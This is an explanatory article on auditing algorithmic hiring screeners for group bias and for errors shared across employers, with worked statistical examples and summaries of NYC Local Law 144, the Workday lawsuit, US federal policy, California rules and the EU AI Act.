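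It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other products. HireVue, a much larger vendor, had over 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers by May 2023, but researchers have no comparable records of its decisions. Systems that read résumés use different information from the pymetrics games. The pymetrics data also end in December 2022, before employers could screen applicants with the language models now in use. A newer system could have smaller gaps between groups and still reject the same people at every employer, or have larger gaps but reject different people at different employers.

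## How to audit for bias and for shared errors

A screener can treat two groups alike and still reject the same people at every employer, so an auditor has to check for both bias and shared errors. The steps below follow an invented case in which an auditor examines the insurer's screeners and those of a bank and a retailer that recruit many of the same people.

### Tracing where the parts came from

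The auditor starts by finding out which years and offices each system's past cases came from, who assigned the labels, and what the labels stand for. The auditor also finds out which base model the developer started from and who set the cut-off. In this case, the insurer and the bank buy from one vendor, which trained a separate model for each on the same purchased résumés. The retailer uses a different vendor, but both vendors built on the same base model. All three systems may therefore share mistakes, but the experiments with shared base models gave mixed results, so the auditor still has to measure the overlap.

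*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how companies assemble hiring systems from parts made by different suppliers. A part that works well alone can do harm in combination. Suppose a program that extracts facts from résumés leaves "years of experience" blank for people who have only worked part-time. That matters little if a recruiter reads the résumé. But if another company's ranking model treats a blank as zero, and the employer requires two years, the system rejects everyone with a blank. If 30% of group B and 10% of group A have only worked part-time, this creates a gap in rejection rates that neither supplier would find by testing its own product.

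To detect a gap, an auditor can submit complete applications and record the final decisions. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated, but that seems too strong for this limited aim. Finding the cause is harder, because the auditor would have to replace one part at a time, which requires every supplier's help. Suppliers also keep updating their parts, so the auditor should record each part's version and date.

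### Testing each position separately

The insurer uses its screeners for ten jobs. In two of them, X and Y, 100 people from each group applied:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (against B) |
| Job Y | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (against A) |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled figures show no gap, although each job has a large one. Pooling also hid most of the adverse impact in the pymetrics records, but seldom through a complete reversal like this one.

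The auditor next asks whether chance could explain a gap of 20 percentage points. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two selection rates, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ the selection rate of both groups combined. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if the screener recommended both groups at the same underlying rate. For job X it is 7.1 points. The actual gap is 2.8 times as large, so $z$ is 2.8. Chance would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about 0.5% of the time, a probability called the p-value. By convention, a gap is significant if its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a $z$ beyond 1.96.

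Significance does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter. With 10,000 applicants from each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% also give a $z$ of 2.8, but the impact ratio is 0.96, so the gap would not count as adverse impact.

Testing many jobs creates another difficulty. If none of the insurer's ten jobs had a real gap, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of them tested as significant ($1-0.95^{10}$). The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used, deals with this by sorting the p-values of all $m$ jobs from smallest to largest and comparing the $i$-th with

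$$\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that is no larger than its limit, then flags that job and every job before it. Suppose jobs X and Y both have p-values of 0.0047, two other jobs have 0.03 and 0.04, and the other six are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The auditor flags only X and Y, although the jobs at 0.03 and 0.04 would have counted as significant if tested on their own.

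An auditor should publish both the corrected and uncorrected lists. The corrected list is better for judging how common gaps are, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected one may matter just as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose to investigate a single employer with a suspicious job.

Some jobs attract too few applicants to test alone. They can be tested together by adding up the squares of their $z$ values, since adding the gaps themselves would let gaps in opposite directions cancel out. For jobs X and Y the sum is 16. If neither job had a real gap, a total that high would occur about 0.03% of the time. With many small jobs, this method can show that some have gaps, but it can't identify which ones.

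Missing group data can affect the impact ratio more than chance does. Suppose another 40 people applied for job X without stating their group, and the screener recommended 20 of them. If those 20 all belonged to group A and the 20 it rejected all belonged to group B, the impact ratio would be 0.5. If the groups were reversed, the ratio would be 1.0. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor should report this range along with the 0.67.

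### Following people from one employer to another

An insurer, a bank and a retailer each run a trainee programme, and 1,000 people applied to all three. Each employer rejected 40% of them. If the decisions were independent, all three would reject about 6.4% of the applicants (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 64. An auditor finds that all three rejected 180, which is 2.8 times as many. Under independence, the count would typically vary by about 8 from one set of 1,000 applicants to another, so chance can't explain the excess.

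Real applicants don't all apply to the same places. For each person, the auditor then multiplies the rejection rates of the positions that person applied for, and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected number rejected everywhere} = \sum_{i}\ \prod_{j \in J_i} r_j$$

Here $J_i$ is the set of positions that person $i$ applied for, and $r_j$ is the share of applicants rejected for position $j$. Someone who applied for two positions with rejection rates of 50% and 80% adds 0.4 to the total.

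To do this, the auditor has to recognise the same person in three companies' files. The companies could replace each applicant's email address with a code, using the same secret method, so that the auditor can match people without learning who they are. The auditor would miss people who use different addresses, and codes alone may not hide the identity of someone with an unusual work history. If the companies won't share records, the auditor could send one set of test applications through all three screeners. This would measure how far the systems agree, but it wouldn't show how often real applicants go through all three.

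### Separating groups and qualifications

An excess of 116 people doesn't show that the three screeners share errors, because some of the applicants may be poor candidates whom all three employers were right to reject. The auditor therefore needs a measure of skill that doesn't come from the screeners, such as a practical test that assessors mark without seeing the screeners' scores. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants pass this test, 300 from group A and 200 from group B.

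| | People | Rejected by each employer | Rejected by all three, if independent | Rejected by all three, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed the test | 300 | 10% | 0.3 | 3 |
| Group B, passed the test | 200 | 35% | 8.6 | 40 |
| Group A, failed the test | 300 | 60% | 64.8 | 75 |
| Group B, failed the test | 200 | 60% | 43.2 | 62 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40% | 117 | 180 |

Calculating the baseline separately for each row raises the expected total from 64 to 117, so differences between the four kinds of applicant account for nearly half of the excess. The remaining excess of 63 people is split almost evenly between those who passed the test and those who failed it. Only the rejections of people who passed are likely to be mistakes. All three employers rejected 40 of the 200 good applicants in group B, or 20%, but only 3 of the 300 in group A, or 1%. The ratio of observed to expected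 rejections is higher for the good applicants in group A (10, compared with 4.7), but it is based on only three people, so the auditor should report the counts as well as the ratios.

Each employer would pass the four-fifths rule here because, overall, it recommends 65% of group A and 52.5% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.81. The rule doesn't distinguish good applicants from poor ones, and it applies to one employer at a time, so it doesn't reveal the 40 people.

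These 40 are strong evidence of a problem, but they don't identify its cause. People who passed the test still differ in how clearly their résumés show their skills, and that alone would make independent screeners agree more often. The practical test may also be flawed. The auditor could check it by comparing the scores of people the employers hired with their later work, separately for each group. Testing all 1,000 applicants would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough, as long as it included people the employers rejected.

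### Looking for a fairer model that works as well

Finding a gap between groups doesn't show whether the organization could avoid it. An auditor has to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or procedure that meets the organization's need equally well with a smaller gap.

Such alternatives often exist because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, not whom they affect. Suppose the data clearly show that, of the 200 applicants for job X, 60 are good (35 from group A and 25 from group B) and 60 are unsuitable. The other 80, 40 from each group, seem equally likely to be good or unsuitable. The insurer wants 100 recommendations, so its model has to take 40 of these 80, and any 40 would give the same expected accuracy. The present model takes 25 from group A and 15 from group B, which produces the 60 and 40 in the first table. A model that took 20 from each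 group would recommend 55 from A and 45 from B, raising the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.82.

There are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 40 people out of 80, but a real model can produce only some of them because it has to give similar people similar scores. Developers can still get different models of about the same accuracy by changing the random starting numbers, the input features or the penalty used in training, but they won't see these alternatives if they stop at the first accurate model.

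To search properly, the developer trains many versions, discards those that are clearly less accurate, and compares the impact ratios of the rest. Some versions will look fair by luck. If a model's true selection rates are 60% for one group and 40% for the other, its measured impact ratio will still reach 0.8 about one time in ten in a test with 100 people from each group, so about five of 50 such models would reach it. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen model again on people whose data was not used to choose it. The developer also needs to test it after release, since Amsterdam's welfare model passed its tests and then failed on new applicants.

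In this search, accuracy means agreement with the labels. If the labels are faulty, as they were for the health-care algorithm that predicted costs, changing what the model predicts could help more than trying a thousand new versions of it.

A similar search might reduce shared errors. The vendor could look for trainee models that are equally accurate but accept some of the 40 good applicants whom everyone rejected. This may achieve less than the arithmetic suggests. Bommasani and colleagues note that, in earlier research, different companies' models varied less in whom they rejected than one might expect. The vendor also won't know the retailer's decisions unless someone shares them.

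### Who can get the necessary records

No one in the example has everything that the auditor needs:

| Step | What it requires | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the parts | Sources of the data and labels, base model, versions, cut-offs | Vendors and their suppliers; employers usually know only their own settings |
| Test each position | Every applicant's group and result, by position | Employers, and vendors that keep client records |
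| Follow people | One person's results at several employers | A vendor, for its own clients; otherwise nobody, unless employers share records |
| Separate by qualification | A measure of skill that includes rejected applicants | Usually nobody, so someone has to collect it |
| Look for a fairer model | The training data and the means to retrain | The vendor |

Employers are in a weak position to audit because they often get only a short summary from the vendor, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi. Vendors may not know how a client uses the scores. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that an audit may need, but they don't have to share it. An outside researcher can run matched-input tests without permission if the product is open to the public, but none of the five steps is possible without help from a company or a legal power to demand records.

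### New York City's required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a much less extensive audit than this. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

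The law doesn't require an employer to act on the audit results (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Laws against discrimination still apply. The vendor may arrange an audit but doesn't have to.

The guidance also lets an auditor combine the records of several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The worked example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) pools records this way. An auditor who followed that example for jobs X and Y could report an impact ratio of 1.0 and comply with the law.

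For tools that give scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group score above the median, but the top 20 scores belong to 15 people from group A and 5 from group B. The published impact ratio is 1.0, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, the ratio based on interviews is 0.33.

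The rules leave other choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet that definition, so an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law.

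Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Some of the rest used test data that had little to do with the tool being audited, and one auditor used a random number generator to fill in applicants' scores. The researchers couldn't identify the job involved in 62% of the audits.

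At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but this figure is hard to interpret because some of the ratios involve very small groups and the law doesn't require a significance test. Also, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if, for each ratio, everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, though they accept that this assumption is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

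They also found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted what looked like the same results for HireVue tools, seemingly from the same underlying analyses. The rules on pooling may allow this, but readers can't find out how JetBlue's screener treats JetBlue's applicants. The matching results do show that these companies use the same vendor's tools, though that disclosure was probably accidental.

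The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

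Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to review published audits more closely and consult technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, and it disputes that non-compliance is widespread. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which has an interest in stricter enforcement because it sells these audits. The firm also produced the duplicated results that Gerchick and colleagues found.

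Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant sees only their own rejection and usually has no way to know that an algorithm was involved, let alone that its impact ratio was 0.67.

### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can force a vendor to hand over records that an auditor can't get. The most closely watched case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. Some of the rejections arrived within minutes of his applying.

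In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had argued that its tools might work differently for each employer, for instance because some learn from an employer's own staff. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court was not persuaded and accepted that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score and screen applicants. It also held that differences in the applicants' qualifications didn't matter at this stage, because they all claimed the same injury, losing a chance to compete on equal terms.

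The standard for that decision was low, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Once both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the collective, and the judge will then look much more closely. Results for each position could be important at that point, because a tool that disadvantages older applicants at some employers and favours them at others, as in jobs X and Y, will be harder to describe as one policy.

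On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss several other claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain, as does a claim that the software uses gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. That would not answer the objection about proxies, since a gap in employment can look like a fact about qualifications and still carry information about disability.

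The ruling allows these claims to proceed but does not decide whether the tools discriminate. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software in the relevant period. If the evidence ever becomes public, it could show much more than the pymetrics records do about how often one vendor's systems reject the same person.

### US federal policy since April 2025

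The four-fifths rule and the search for a fairer model come from the law on disparate impact, which can make an employer liable for a practice that harms one group more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended the harm. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejects disparate-impact liability, and the Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in civil rights cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

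On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law means, issued an opinion that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, and the Justice Department said they had pressured employers into discriminating by race to avoid unequal results. In its view, an employer can justify a test by showing that it is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. People who sue must show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce less inequality.

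The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out that applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims unless the courts decide otherwise. New York City's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio, so withdrawing the federal guidelines would not remove that calculation.

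If courts adopt the opinion's reading, the last step of the audit becomes the most important one for applicants, because they would have to produce a fairer model that works just as well. Only the vendor has the data to build one. A plaintiff could ask a court to order access to that data, but would first need enough evidence to avoid dismissal.

Employers now have reasons both to test for gaps and to avoid testing. Testing may create evidence for a private lawsuit, and if an employer switches models to help one racial group, someone from another group might sue. But an employer could also miss a gap that a court later holds against it if it doesn't test. Choosing among equally accurate models that don't use race is probably easier to defend than changing individual scores, but courts will have to decide that.

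### California and the European Union

California is moving in the other direction. Its Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the related records for four years. An auditor would need these records to test past positions or follow applicants over time. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported that state regulators believe existing discrimination law fully applies to these systems, and that legislators were working on further bills about testing and transparency for both employers and developers. California's rules may also protect people outside the state. In the Workday case, the company argued that they don't cover people elsewhere who apply for jobs elsewhere. Judge Lin rejected that argument because Workday allegedly ran its screening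 from its California headquarters.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and, unlike New York City's law, places duties on vendors as well as employers. Vendors must use representative data, document its source, and check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Employers must provide human oversight, monitor the results, and tell applicants about the system. These duties cover much of the first step of the audit. They may do less for the second because, as Sharma and Molamohammadi observe, a model trained on representative data for one company can still produce gaps among another's applicants.

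Under the Act as passed, these duties were to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a company should check which date applies.

### Does any of these rules ask about shared errors?

None of these rules requires anyone to count the people whom several employers reject. Local Law 144 deals with groups, as the federal guidelines did, and the AI Act's duties apply to one system at a time. The law firm CMS, in *When hiring algorithms think alike* (2026), observes that existing rules focus on individual employers and are poorly suited to this problem. The Workday case comes closest to addressing it, because the court treated one vendor's software as a common policy across many employers. But the claims are still about age, race, sex and disability. Someone who belongs to no protected group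 and is rejected by every employer because of an unusual career would have no such claim.

Bommasani and colleagues explain why US agencies would struggle to detect the problem using their present methods. Large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC every year, but only as anonymous totals, so nobody can follow a person from one employer to another. Measures of market concentration don't help much either, because they show each vendor's market share but not whom its models reject.

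Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get records from vendors, which already hold many employers' decisions about the same applicants. If privacy rules prevent this, agencies could at least monitor how long people spend looking for work, although many other things affect that. They also recommend that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

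New York City could start with a small change to its rules, requiring vendors that pool several employers' records for an audit to give each applicant the same code in every employer's file. These vendors already gather most of what the third step requires. With shared codes, the auditor could use the records to calculate impact ratios for each position and to count the people whom every employer rejected.
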